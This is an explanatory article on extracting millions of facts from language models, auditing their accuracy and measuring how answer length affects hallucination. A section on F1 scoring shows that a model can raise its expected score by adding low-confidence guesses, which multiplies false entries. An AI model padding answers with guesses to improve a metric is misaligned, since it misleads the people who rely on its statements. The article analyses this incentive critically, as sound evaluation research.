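# Hallucination and variance when language models are asked for large numbers of facts

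## Asking a language model for everything it knows

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It learns facts in the process, because predicting text about Vienna well requires predicting that "Austria" follows "Vienna is the capital of". People usually ask for these facts one question at a time, but they can also ask for everything the model can state about Vienna, then everything about each person, building and orchestra in the reply, and so on through millions of subjects. Researchers have done this several times since 2024, spending thousands of dollars on each run. The resulting lists are very long, and some of the entries are made up.

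### How a model holds a fact

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has billions of them. "Parametric knowledge" usually means whatever a model can state from those numbers alone, without a search engine or a document. The model does not store facts as entries in a table, such as a row for Vienna. A card in *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), a jigsaw puzzle for teaching the public about AI, is titled "ChatGPT is not a database" and explains that answers come from probabilities and that the model cannot look anything up. Chatbots can now also search the web, but the results may differ from what the model would have produced unaided.

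The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, give the standard formula for the probability of a text $\mathbf{w}$ whose token at position $t$ is $w_t$:

$$p(\mathbf{w}) = \prod_t p(w_t \mid w_{t-1}, \dots, w_1)$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. To compute it, the network converts the preceding text into a vector, uses its parameters to score every token in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A sampling program picks a token and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. A three-hundred-word answer takes a few hundred of these rounds.

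A language model always ranks some token highest, whether or not its training text established the answer. Petroni and colleagues gave BERT, an early model that fills gaps in sentences, the words "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in" and a blank. BERT gave Rome and Florence probabilities of about 17% each, Naples 15%, Milan 9% and Bologna 8%. The right answer is Florence. BERT had clearly learned that an Italian city belongs in the blank, but had almost no basis for telling the right city from the wrong ones. Its wrong answers to other prompts were also generally of the right type.

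Papers differ on whether to call what a language model states "knowledge". *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argues against it, because a bare model only predicts sequences. Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023), in *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*, count whatever a model states as a belief, and a belief that is true of the world as knowledge. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, use "knowledge base" because the field does, but consider "belief base" equally appropriate. Judging by output is convenient because makers of commercial models let others see only the output, but output alone doesn't distinguish a remembered birthplace from an invented one.

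### Entities and triples

An entity is a named thing that facts are about, such as a person, city, company or film. A triple is one fact written as subject, predicate and object, such as (Vienna, capital of, Austria). The object can be another entity, like Austria, or a plain value, such as a date or an area of 414.87 km². A knowledge base is a collection of triples. Volunteers built the largest public one, Wikidata, which holds about 1.6 billion statements.

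Triples are popular because software can count and compare them and check each one, and because the object of one triple can be the subject of another, which links them into a graph. Some facts don't fit easily into three parts. A distance involves two places and a number, so a model may invent a predicate like "distanceToDresden" to express it as a triple.

### One question, or all of them

Open-ended elicitation means asking a language model for everything it can state about an entity. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) contrasts the ordinary way of testing a model with this approach, using examples close to "What is the birth date of Martin Luther King?" and "Tell me everything you know about Martin Luther King." The first question has one right answer, while the open request doesn't specify which facts to list, how many to give, or where to stop. Nobody has a complete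 answer key for grading the response to the open request.

The reason to ask a language model for everything it knows is availability bias. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this in 1973 as the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People who write benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers, have a version of the same problem. They ask about what occurred to them or what some database happened to record, and the score doesn't measure anything else. A model may know a great deal that no question covers, or it may do well on the questions and know little else.

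Wikidata has no property for hobbies, for example, so a test that draws its questions from Wikidata can't cover them. When Hu and colleagues put open requests to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, they got 24,000 triples about people's hobbies and 84,000 about art styles, another property that Wikidata lacks. These counts don't show how many of the triples are true. *Epistemic Twins* (2026) makes the same criticism of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to trace outputs back to particular weights, because researchers there also have to know what they are looking for.

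*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) compares ChatGPT's answers about what it knows with a knowledge base drawn from GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model. When asked how many individual persons it knew, ChatGPT replied that it did not "know" any, while the knowledge base had 1.2 million. When asked whether it knew more about Chinese or Canadian entities, it picked Chinese, but the knowledge base had more than three Canadian entities for every Chinese one. ChatGPT had no count to report because next-token prediction does not keep one.

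Experimenters still influence the answers to open requests through the wording and language of their prompts. The prompts for that GPT-4.1 collection were in English, and 91.5% of the resulting content was in English.

### From filling blanks to crawling

Petroni and colleagues started this line of work in 2019 with a test set named LAMA. They took triples from existing collections and turned each into a sentence with a gap, using a hand-written template for each kind of fact. They defined a model as knowing (Dante, born-in, Florence) if it can fill the blank in "Dante was born in ___". On about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, the larger version of BERT ranked the right word first 32% of the time. The rate was 74.5% for relations where each subject has one object and each object one subject, as with capitals, and 24% for relations where subjects and objects can each have several matches.

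Petroni and colleagues called such results a lower bound, because they tried only one template for each fact and a different wording might have retrieved it. The results may also have overstated what the models knew. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review, describes later experiments in which BERT's accuracy fell steeply when researchers added an irrelevant statement or a negation to the prompt, and others in which it could guess answers from surface cues in the wording. LAMA could also test only triples that somebody already had.

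Cohen and colleagues dropped that requirement in 2023. Their method, LMCRAWL, starts with only the name of an entity. GPT-3 first lists the relations that apply to the entity, such as "educated at" and "place of birth" for Alan Turing. It then lists the objects of each relation in response to a separate prompt. For "educated at", these are King's College and Sherborne School. Half of the worked examples in the prompt for objects have the answer "Don't know", and Cohen and colleagues took those from questions that GPT-3 had answered wrongly. They also reworded each entity and relation to catch facts that one phrasing missed, and kept an object only if at least two phrasings of the relation produced it.

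The objects can then become subjects, which makes the method a crawl. Cohen and colleagues ran it from 140 starting entities and stopped at two hops, which gave about 70 facts per starting entity on their development set. They went no further because of the cost of the calls and because a mistake at one node tends to produce more mistakes in the nodes reached from it.

### The GPTKB loop

Hu and colleagues went from dozens of facts to 101 million, largely by simplifying the method. They ask for all the facts about an entity in one prompt, because the two-step version, which uses a separate prompt for each relation, does not scale. They call the resulting knowledge base GPTKB. Repeating open-ended elicitation on every new entity and storing the answers as a knowledge base is called knowledge materialization.

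The run began with a single name, Vannevar Bush, the American engineer who imagined hyperlinked documents in 1945. From there it went round this loop:

1. Send GPT-4o-mini the name of the subject and ask for every fact it has, as triples. At least one triple must state what kind of thing the subject is. If the model does not know the subject, it should return an empty list.
2. Go through the objects of those triples and pick out the named entities. For Bush these include MIT, his employer, and Everett, Massachusetts, his birthplace. Dates, web addresses and long phrases stay in the knowledge base as plain values.
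3. Put every entity that has not come up before into a queue.
4. Take the next names from the queue and return to step 1, finishing each layer of the graph before starting the one below.

MIT is one hop from Bush, Alan Turing two, Kyoto three. Hu and colleagues stopped at the tenth layer.

Step 2 takes some care because almost anything can appear as an object, and early versions of the crawl drifted into translations and facts about words. Off-the-shelf software for recognizing names did badly, since most of it was trained on full sentences and here it was given only bare labels. Hu and colleagues eventually had GPT-4o-mini itself separate the names from the other objects.

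The choice of Bush as the starting subject hardly matters, because general knowledge is so densely linked that a crawl from almost any well-connected subject soon reaches the same central entities. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) checked this on small crawls confined to ancient Babylon. Crawls from ten different subjects, including a king, a minor goddess and the Akkadian language, averaged 1,683 entities, compared with 1,670 for ten crawls that all started from Hammurabi.

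What comes out of the loop is messy, because each request goes out without sight of the others. GPT-4o-mini produced 788,000 different names for relations, with "instanceOf", "isA" and "InstanceOf" all among them. So a consolidation phase follows. The program sorts the relation names by frequency and compares each name $r$ with all the more frequent ones, using embeddings, which are vectors that lie close together when texts have similar meanings. It merges $r$ into its nearest match if their similarity exceeds

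$$1.4 \times \frac{\log f(r)}{\log f_{\max}}$$

where $f(r)$ is how often $r$ occurs and $f_{\max}$ is the count for the commonest relation. The threshold can never fall below 0.75 or rise above 0.95. If the commonest relation occurs three million times, a relation with 10,000 uses needs a similarity of about 0.86, and one with 1,000 uses needs only 0.75. Rare names therefore disappear into common ones fairly easily, while common ones mostly survive. This left 567,000 relations. The same procedure took the classes, such as "film" or "company", from 103,000 down to 4,715, and the model then arranged them in a hierarchy. Merging duplicate entities is harder, and the first GPTKB attempted it only for people.

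### Scale and cost

Hu and colleagues queried the model about 5.8 million entities and got non-empty answers for 2.9 million. The crawl took 27 hours because OpenAI's batch service let them run up to 100 batches of 10,000 entities in parallel. It cost $3,500, including trial runs. They estimate the cost per correct triple at $0.0001, compared with earlier estimates of $0.01 to $0.15 for automatic construction and $2 to $6 for manual work.

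The group has since repeated the exercise on two stronger models. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) ran the same method on GPT-4.1, again down to the tenth layer. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to state the facts and the cheaper GPT-5-mini to sort the objects. It also changed the loop to check during the crawl whether a name refers to an entity it already has.

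| Version | Model stating the facts | Triples | Entities | Running time | API cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | 27 hours | $3,500 |
| GPTKB v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | 18 days | $14,136 |
| GPTKB 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 1.59 million | 70 days | $6,992 |

The table can't be used to rank the models by how much they know, because researchers capped the first two crawls before the queue was empty, and the third used a different procedure. Cost also limited which models were crawled. Hu and colleagues estimated that a run on the full-size GPT-4o would cost about $825,000, and did not do one. All three models come from OpenAI, and Ghosh and colleagues know of no comparable project on any other model.

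Hu and colleagues also try to infer storage capacity from the first run. Press estimates put GPT-4o-mini at about 8 billion parameters, or 79 for each of the 101 million triples, and they treat this as a bound on how densely a real model stores facts. This seems to overstate the density, since the triples include false ones, which the model may never have stored.

### Many facts, without inventions

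Cost was easier to manage than hallucination, the field's word for statements that a model makes up. Hu and colleagues wanted a method that would get "a high quantity, without encouraging hallucinations". These aims conflict because the amount of information a model has varies widely between entities. GPT-4o-mini can produce a long list of facts about Einstein, but it may have only three about a minor footballer, so a request for fifty encourages it to make up the other forty-seven.

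Without guidance on how many triples to expect, the model returned lists of too similar a length for every subject, so Hu and colleagues added a hint to the prompt that ties the number of facts to the subject's popularity. The hint does not indicate which facts are correct. GPTKB's entry for Jorge Cham, the cartoonist behind *PHD Comics*, has 13 statements. Most are right, including his occupation and his comic, but the spouse is made up, and nothing in the entry distinguishes that statement from the others. Such errors can also spread in a crawl. If an invented name is accepted as a named entity, it joins the queue, and the model is then prompted for everything it knows about a person who does not exist.

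## How true, false and missing facts are counted

The 13 statements in the entry for Jorge Cham include an error, the invented spouse. The entry also leaves out true facts about Cham, and some of its statements may be too obscure for any website to confirm or contradict. Researchers count these cases differently, and the choice can affect the score more than the model does. The first GPTKB is 31% or 92% accurate, depending on how one counts the unconfirmed facts.

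### Kinds of error

A fabricated entity is one that does not exist. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini sometimes kept adding numbers to a name, so the first GPTKB contains "Agent 71", "Agent 72" and "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI". Those are easy to spot, but other invented names sound ordinary. For BeQu, the benchmark in *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski made up 100 names to test whether models would return an empty list. One was "U-Bahn Dresden", although Dresden has no underground railway.

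A false fact is a wrong statement about something real. For example, one model gave 1977 as the birth year of the cinematographer Robbie Ryan, but Wikipedia gives 1970. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 attributed the Donald L. Conner House, a historic building in the US, to the architect Bruce Goff and placed it in Norman, Oklahoma, but the reference contradicts both statements. Goff was a real architect who taught in Norman, so the two errors are consistent with each other and look convincing.

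An outdated fact used to be true. GPT-4.1's training data ends around June 2024, so a triple from it that names Pope Francis as head of the Catholic Church would have been true then but false since his death in April 2025. Some triples only look outdated. GPTKB v1.5, the collection of triples from GPT-4.1, gives William McKinley, who died in 1901, as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district. Ghosh and colleagues point out that he had represented the 17th district, so this triple is false rather than outdated.

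BeQu has no separate label for outdated facts. Its reference texts date from March 2026, so a model with an earlier cutoff can lose points for a fact that was correct in its training data. Giordano and Razniewski reviewed 100 of the entities and concluded that knowledge about 25 was likely to change in the short or medium term, which suggests the problem is modest for now.

An unverified entry is one that the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts. For example, one model placed Derozio Memorial College in Rajarhat, while the passages shown to the judge put it in Kolkata. Rajarhat is a locality of Kolkata, so the entry may well be right, but the passages don't establish it. Unverified entries about obscure people are hard to tell from fabricated ones. Ghosh and colleagues had this difficulty with "John Stewart (British Army officer, died 1811)", an ambiguous and little-documented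 subject.

A missing fact is in the reference collection but not in the model's answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 returned five triples about the Conner House and left out the architect, the construction date and the address. It may still have been able to name the architect if asked directly. A fact can also be counted as missing because the judge is too strict about wording. One model described the Ramal de Braga as a railway line and listed its connections, operator and length, but got no credit for the reference fact that it is a "branch line".

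### Precision, recall and F1

Let $S$ be the number of facts that a model stated, $N$ the number in the reference collection, and $T$ the number that are in both. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, give the standard definitions, which in these symbols are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{T}{S}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{T}{N}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2}{\frac{1}{\text{precision}} + \frac{1}{\text{recall}}} = \frac{2T}{S+N}$$

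Suppose the reference collection has 30 facts about a small town. The model states 10 facts, and 8 of them are in the collection. Precision is 8/10, or 80%. Recall is 8/30, or 27%. F1 is 16/40, or 0.40. These scores are close to GPT-5.4's results on BeQu.

The ordinary average of 80% and 27% is 53%. F1 is a harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower number, so a model can't get a good score by stating only the fact it is most likely to get right. An answer that gave a single correct fact about the town would have a precision of 100% and an F1 of 0.06.

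### When a guess pays

Now suppose the model can add one more fact, and there is a chance $q$ that it is true and matches something still missing. $S$ goes up by one for certain, and $T$ goes up by one with probability $q$. The expected F1 rises if

$$\frac{2(T+q)}{S+N+1} > \frac{2T}{S+N}$$

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves

$$q > \frac{T}{S+N} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

For the town, that is 8/40, or 20%, so a guess with a 21% chance of being right improves the expected score. One such guess barely changes F1, but the effects of several add up. If the model adds ten guesses, each with a 30% chance of being right, and three are right, it has 11 true facts among 20 entries. F1 rises from 0.40 to 0.44, while precision falls from 80% to 55% and the number of false entries rises from two to nine.

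Lipton and colleagues proved a general version for calibrated probabilities, meaning that 30% of the items with a stated probability of 30% are positive. The rule that maximizes F1 then accepts every item whose probability is at least half of the F1 that the rule achieves. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the same result by setting a derivative to zero. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold can't exceed 50%, and it falls as the model gets worse. BERT gave Florence a 17% probability of being Conti's birthplace, so the rule would reject that answer at an F1 of 0.40, where the threshold is 20%, and accept it at 0.30, where the threshold is 15%. Lipton and colleagues also showed that a classifier with no information maximizes F1 by answering yes to everything. They call this undesirable, and it is especially harmful for a knowledge base, which would accept every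 false candidate.

The alternative is a score that adds 1 for each true entry and subtracts a fixed penalty $c$ for each false one. A guess then pays if

$$q - c(1-q) > 0, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad q > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

The break-even chance is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes writing such a rule into the instructions of ordinary benchmarks. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, since a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points and "I don't know" scores zero. With that penalty, the break-even chance is $t$.

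At an F1 of 0.40, the break-even chance is the same as with a penalty of 0.25, so one true entry makes up for four false ones. With a penalty of 1, the ten guesses about the town would have cut the score from 6 to 2. The drawback of a fixed penalty is that somebody has to choose it, and the right value depends on the use. A penalty of 0.25 is presumably too low for naming the wrong spouse in a biography.

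BeQu ranks models by F1, which a guess tends to raise if its chance of being correct is more than half the model's current F1. The best model scored 0.452, so a guess with a 23% chance of being correct would leave its score roughly unchanged, and the threshold is lower for the other models. This rule is only approximate here, because BeQu checks precision against passages of text and recall against a list of triples. A true fact that is in the passages but not on the list can raise precision without raising recall.

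### Checking facts against a source

These formulas need somebody to decide which facts are true. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the procedure that most later audits follow. They gave models the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by the name of one of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Human annotators split each reply into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and a different group checked these against English Wikipedia. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts.

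The score is the share of atomic facts that Wikipedia supports, averaged over replies. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, scored 42.5%, and the ChatGPT of early 2023 scored 58.3%. Min and colleagues measured whether a named source supports each fact, which they distinguish from whether the fact is true, and they did not measure recall. They also left refusals out of the average. ChatGPT declined to answer for 14% of the people, and its score would have been 50% if each refusal had counted as zero.

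Human checking cost $4 per reply, so Min and colleagues built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages and has a language model compare each fact with them. Its error rate was below 2%. Both versions label relevant facts only as supported or not supported, which groups contradicted facts with facts that Wikipedia doesn't mention. Min and colleagues looked at 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI, a system with web search, and found that 13 were each contradicted by a sentence in Wikipedia. Seven were errors only in the sense that Wikipedia would probably have mentioned them if they were true, and three were annotators' mistakes.

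SAFE, from 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search and used GPT-3.5 to check the facts. According to *HalluLens*, a 2025 benchmark paper, it also added a kind of recall. Nobody has a full list of true facts to compare a long answer with, so SAFE's developers replaced $N$ with a fixed number $K$, based on how long people like answers to be. They called the resulting score F1@K. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with $K$ at 64 and 66.4 with $K$ at 178, so the score depends largely on the choice of $K$. This kind of recall also gives a trivial fact as much credit as an important one.

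### Two audits of GPTKB

Hu and colleagues checked 1,000 triples from the first GPTKB. They searched the web for each triple's subject and object together and collected the text snippets from the top five results. They then used Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a judge, with the task of comparing each triple with its snippets rather than relying on its own knowledge. The model rated 31% of the triples true, 61% plausible, 1% implausible and 7% false. A similar check on entities, using search results for the name alone, found 74% verifiable, 9% plausible and 17% unverifiable.

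These figures are now mostly of historical interest, and larger models did much better even at the time. In samples of about 20,000 entities, web snippets confirmed 38% of the triples from GPT-4o-mini, 69% from Llama-3.1-70B and 78% from GPT-4o.

Ghosh and colleagues used the same kind of snippets and the same judge on GPTKB v1.5, sampling 100 triples from each layer of the crawl. They found 75% true and 5.5% plausible, which leaves 19.5% false. They contrast this with GPT-4.1's 90.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The comparison is loose because a multiple-choice question lists the right answer among its options.

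To find out what goes wrong, Ghosh and colleagues then checked random triples by hand until they had 50 that they could not verify as correct:

- 32 of them (64%) had a wrong object, mostly something related to the right one, as with McKinley and the Ohio district.
- Nine (18%) had a problematic subject, which either did not exist, was ambiguous or was very obscure.
- Nine (18%) had a dubious predicate. For the television series *Connections*, the predicate was "hasMethod" and the object was "tt0078588", which is the series' number in the film database IMDb.

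The 64% is based on only 50 triples, so its margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. GPT-4.1 probably did not make all the predicate errors. Ghosh and colleagues think many arose later, when software merged similar relation names, so the IMDb number may have been correct in the model's original output. The subject errors also group an obscure officer who really existed with an invented one.

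### How BeQu works

The GPTKB audits measured precision on a small sample and relied on the results a search engine returned that day. BeQu uses a fixed set of texts and also measures recall. Giordano and Razniewski drew random Wikipedia titles and kept those with an article of at least 2,000 characters and at least 10 statements in Wikidata. A language model then removed names it rated as ambiguous, uninformative or unsuitable. They continued until they had 10,000 entities. These filters exclude much of what a crawl finds, since on average only 43% of the entities in a layer of GPTKB v1.5 are in Wikidata.

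For each entity, Giordano and Razniewski collected the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. To measure precision, they cut the full texts into passages of at most 500 characters, about 464 per entity. To measure recall, they used a language model to extract about 110 reference triples per entity from the Wikipedia article and the search snippets.

To measure precision, a program finds the ten passages most similar to a triple that the model stated, and a judge labels the triple as entailed, contradicted or neutral. If the passages conflict, the judge must choose neutral. To measure recall, the judge receives one reference triple and everything the model stated about the entity, and decides whether the reference triple follows from it. The judge is Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open model from Google. For most experiments, Giordano and Razniewski used 500 of the entities and sampled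 1,000 triples for precision and 1,000 for recall, giving each entity the same weight.

Giordano and Razniewski also tested the judge, Gemma, by checking 200 of its decisions by hand. They agreed with about 80% of the decisions overall (84% for precision and 75% for recall). The GPTKB audits had not tested their judge. Hu and colleagues had argued that language models could already do this kind of comparison, citing 92% accuracy on a standard test.

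They then ran facts with known answers through the precision check. The judge accepted 91.5% of the 7,479 triples that came from Wikipedia. When they swapped the object for one from another entity with the same predicate, such as somebody else's birth date, it accepted only 2.2%. The check therefore rarely accepts a randomly wrong fact, but such facts are easier to catch than the errors that models make, which often involve a related person or place. A model that stated only facts from Wikipedia would score around 91.5%, so precision much above that level means little.

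The recall figures are harder to interpret because about 94 of the 110 reference triples per entity come from web snippets, and only 56.2% of those web triples passed the precision check. Giordano and Razniewski attribute this mostly to relevant passages that the search missed and to web triples that were noisy or off-topic. Some of the facts counted as missing are therefore ones that no sensible answer would include.

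The reference collection is also incomplete. For 100 entities, Giordano and Razniewski extended the search from 20 web documents to as many as 200, and estimated that the smaller set held 41% of the information in the larger one. If a model states a true fact that appears only in the additional documents, the fact gets a neutral label and lowers the model's precision. Leaving the fact out doesn't lower its recall. BeQu can still rank models, since it compares them all with the same texts, but a recall of 30% does not mean that a model can state 30% of all the facts about an entity.

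### Facts that nobody could confirm

Audits disagree most over facts that the judge could neither confirm nor reject. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory, following links from one article to the next much as GPTKB follows triples. They took a random sample of 1,000 articles, extracted up to ten claims from each and compared them with Wikipedia. They searched by the subject's name alone so that a false claim couldn't influence which evidence came up. The judge, GPT-4.1-nano, found 68.4% of the claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% "insufficient", meaning that the evidence from Wikipedia was not enough to decide either way.

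*LLMpedia* defines precision as supported claims divided by supported plus refuted claims, leaving out unverified ones. GPT-5-mini's precision is 97.1% by that definition. BeQu counts neutral facts against the model, so the same articles would score 68.4% under its definition. The table applies each definition to all four audits.

| Audit | Supported | Undecided | Contradicted | Precision without undecided facts | Precision if undecided facts count as true |
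|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB (GPT-4o-mini) | 31% | 61% | 8% | 79% | 92% |
| GPTKB v1.5 (GPT-4.1) | 75% | 5.5% | 19.5% | 79% | 80.5% |
| BeQu (average of 20 models) | 64% | 24% | 11.5% | 85% | 88.5% |
| LLMpedia (GPT-5-mini) | 68.4% | 30.5% | 1.2% | 97% | 99% |

If only confirmed facts count as true, GPT-4.1 is far ahead of GPT-4o-mini, at 75% to 31%. If undecided facts are excluded, the two are level, and if plausible facts count as true, GPT-4o-mini, the older and smaller model, scores more than 11 points higher. GPT-4o-mini is unlikely to have been more accurate. More likely, the two audits applied the label "plausible" differently, since the first gave the judge four labels and the second only three. GPT-4.1 probably is more accurate, but the size of the improvement from 31% to 75% is unreliable.

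The low rate of refuted claims in *LLMpedia* also depends on the judge's instructions, which forbid it to mark a claim as refuted unless the evidence contains a statement that is incompatible with it. This is reasonable, because most true facts are missing from most sources, but the judge cannot refute an invented claim if nobody has written about the matter. If an article gave Jorge Cham a made-up spouse and Wikipedia did not mention his marriage, the judge would mark the claim "insufficient". The 1.2% is therefore closer to a minimum for the share of false claims than to an estimate of it.

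GPT-5-mini's accuracy is somewhere between 68.4%, if all the unverified claims are false, and about 99%, if they are all true. Saeed and Razniewski's data therefore don't establish their conclusion that the gap between 68.4% and the model's result of about 90% on MMLU "is a coverage problem, not a hallucination problem".

Some of the unverified claims are true. Saeed and Razniewski's *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a companion paper about the project's website, gives the example of an article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Wikipedia supported four of the article's ten claims and didn't settle the other six. A search of other selected websites confirmed five of those six. The companion paper also describes the remainder more cautiously, as "long-tail knowledge or plausible hallucination", and adds that the evidence isn't enough to determine which.

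The 68.4% covers only the 567 of the 1,000 sampled subjects that had a Wikipedia page. If the articles on the other 433 counted as entirely unverified, Wikipedia would support about 39% of the claims in the sample. Saeed and Razniewski searched for other sources on those 433 subjects and found usable ones for 311. For these, the judge rated 57.6% of the claims supported, 0.6% refuted and 41.8% undecided. They found no usable evidence for the remaining 122 subjects.

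## Why longer answers contain more errors

A model's measured accuracy depends on how much it writes, as well as on how people count errors. A 100-word biography might cover only a birth date, an occupation and the best-known achievements. A 500-word biography also covers schools, relatives and minor jobs, and models get those details wrong more often.

There are three main explanations. The first is error propagation, in which an early mistake might cause more mistakes later because each new token depends on all the text before it. The second, the long-context hypothesis, is that accuracy falls as the preceding text gets longer, even if that text is correct. The third is facts exhaustion, in which the model states its most reliable facts first and has only doubtful ones left if the answer must continue. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, dividing one long request into several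 short ones would help if the problem is long context, but it wouldn't give the model more facts that are reliable.

### The length effect in GPT-4o

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested all three explanations on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They asked it for biographies of the 183 people in FActScore and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They varied only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words in steps of 100.

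They scored the answers much as FActScore does, but checked any fact that the Wikipedia page didn't support against the results of one Google search. Facts that still had no support counted as errors. On a sample of 786 facts, this procedure agreed with human annotators 89% of the time, compared with 84% for SAFE and 70% for the original FActScore method.

The biographies were 94.5% precise at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, precision fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. These declines are small, but the number of errors grows faster than the text. If the number of facts is proportional to the number of words, a 500-word biography has five times as many facts as a 100-word one and almost nine times as many errors.

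Some of the decline may come from the scoring, because longer answers contain more obscure details, which are harder to confirm even when they are true.

### The precision of the added facts

Average precision makes the extra text look better than it is, because the average includes the accurate opening. Marginal precision is the precision of only those facts that are added when an answer is made longer. Suppose an answer of $L_1$ words has precision $P_1$ and a longer one of $L_2$ words has precision $P_2$. If the longer answer keeps the facts of the shorter one, and facts are proportional to words, then

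$$P_{\text{added}} = \frac{L_2P_2 - L_1P_1}{L_2 - L_1}$$

Going from 100 to 200 words gives (200 × 92.2 − 100 × 94.5) / 100, or 89.9%. The same calculation for the GPT-4o biographies as a whole gives this table:

| Part of the biography | Precision of this part | Average precision up to this point |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 words | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Words 100 to 200 | 89.9% | 92.2% |
| Words 200 to 500 | 89.4% | 90.5% |

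Average precision keeps falling, but the precision of the added text drops once, by almost five points, and then barely changes, so the decline seems to come early rather than steadily. The average keeps falling after 200 words mainly because the more precise opening makes up less and less of the answer. Results by sentence fit this pattern. In another of their experiments, Zhao and colleagues found that the first sentence of a biography was 97.1% precise and the second 92.0%, while everything after the first sentence averaged 90.8%. The first sentence usually contains easy facts, such as that Harrison Ford is an American actor.

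Whether to ask for a longer answer depends on marginal precision, the share of the added facts that are true. Under the rule that adds one point for a true fact and subtracts nine for a false one, added facts raise the score only if more than 90% of them are true. The 500-word biographies are above that threshold overall, at 90.5%, but the 400 words after the first 100 are only 89.5% precise, so they lower the score. With 20 facts per 100 words, the score is 9 points at 100 words, 8.8 at 200 and 5 at 500.

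The calculation is approximate because a longer answer can change details from the shorter one as well as add new ones. In a 100-word answer about the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o dated the start of his term as chief justice in Andhra Pradesh to February 2010. In a 200-word answer, it gave 2009, which is wrong. Zhao and colleagues use this to illustrate a model running out of facts, but the example is awkward because GPT-4o had given the right year in the shorter answer.

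Older models had a much larger gap in accuracy between early and late facts. In *Know When To Stop*, Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) had Meta's Llama 2 write 500 biographies, which averaged 44 facts each, 44.6% of them true. For each biography they found the "drift point", the place that best separates mostly true facts from mostly false ones. Stopping there would have left 10 facts per biography, 81.7% of them true, but would have lost 58% of the true facts. This implies that about 34% of the other 34 facts were true.

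That contrast is exaggerated, because Spataru and colleagues chose each cut knowing which facts were true, and even a random sequence has some cut that looks good in hindsight. When they compared the results with random reorderings of the facts, they still found a significant separation in more than 40% of the biographies. The drift also tended to start early, and in 37% of the biographies the drift point fell within the first tenth of the facts.

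### Errors that lead to more errors

Zhao and colleagues looked for error propagation in two ways. First, they turned each biography into a series of ones for unsupported facts and zeros for supported ones, and computed its autocorrelation. Let $d_t$ be the value for fact number $t$ minus the biography's share of errors. For a biography of $N$ facts,

$$r_k = \frac{d_1d_{1+k} + d_2d_{2+k} + \dots + d_{N-k}d_N}{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_N^2}$$

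The coefficient $r_k$ is positive if an error is more likely than usual $k$ facts after another error. It was about 0.1 for the next fact and close to zero for gaps of two to eight facts. The 0.1 doesn't necessarily mean that one error caused the next, because neighbouring facts often concern the same thing, such as a film and its release date, and a model that knows little about the film may get both wrong.

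In their other test, they altered facts in the first sentence of each biography, for example moving Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and had GPT-4o continue from there. The second sentence was 91.5% precise, compared with 92.0% after the original opening. All the text after the first sentence was 91.17% precise with the false opening and 90.79% with the original one, so the errors did not accumulate.

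This is good evidence about birth dates, but few later facts depend on a birth date. If the opening had called Ford a rugby player, the rest of the answer might have been very different. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied cases where one false statement requires another. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and then justified it. For instance, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime, then factored it as 13 × 745, which is actually 9685.

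In a separate session, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false justifications as wrong, and GPT-4 identified 87% of its own. Lack of knowledge therefore doesn't explain most of these errors. But Zhang and colleagues designed the questions so that a wrong answer would need a false justification, and they only suggested that models also make such errors in open-ended text.

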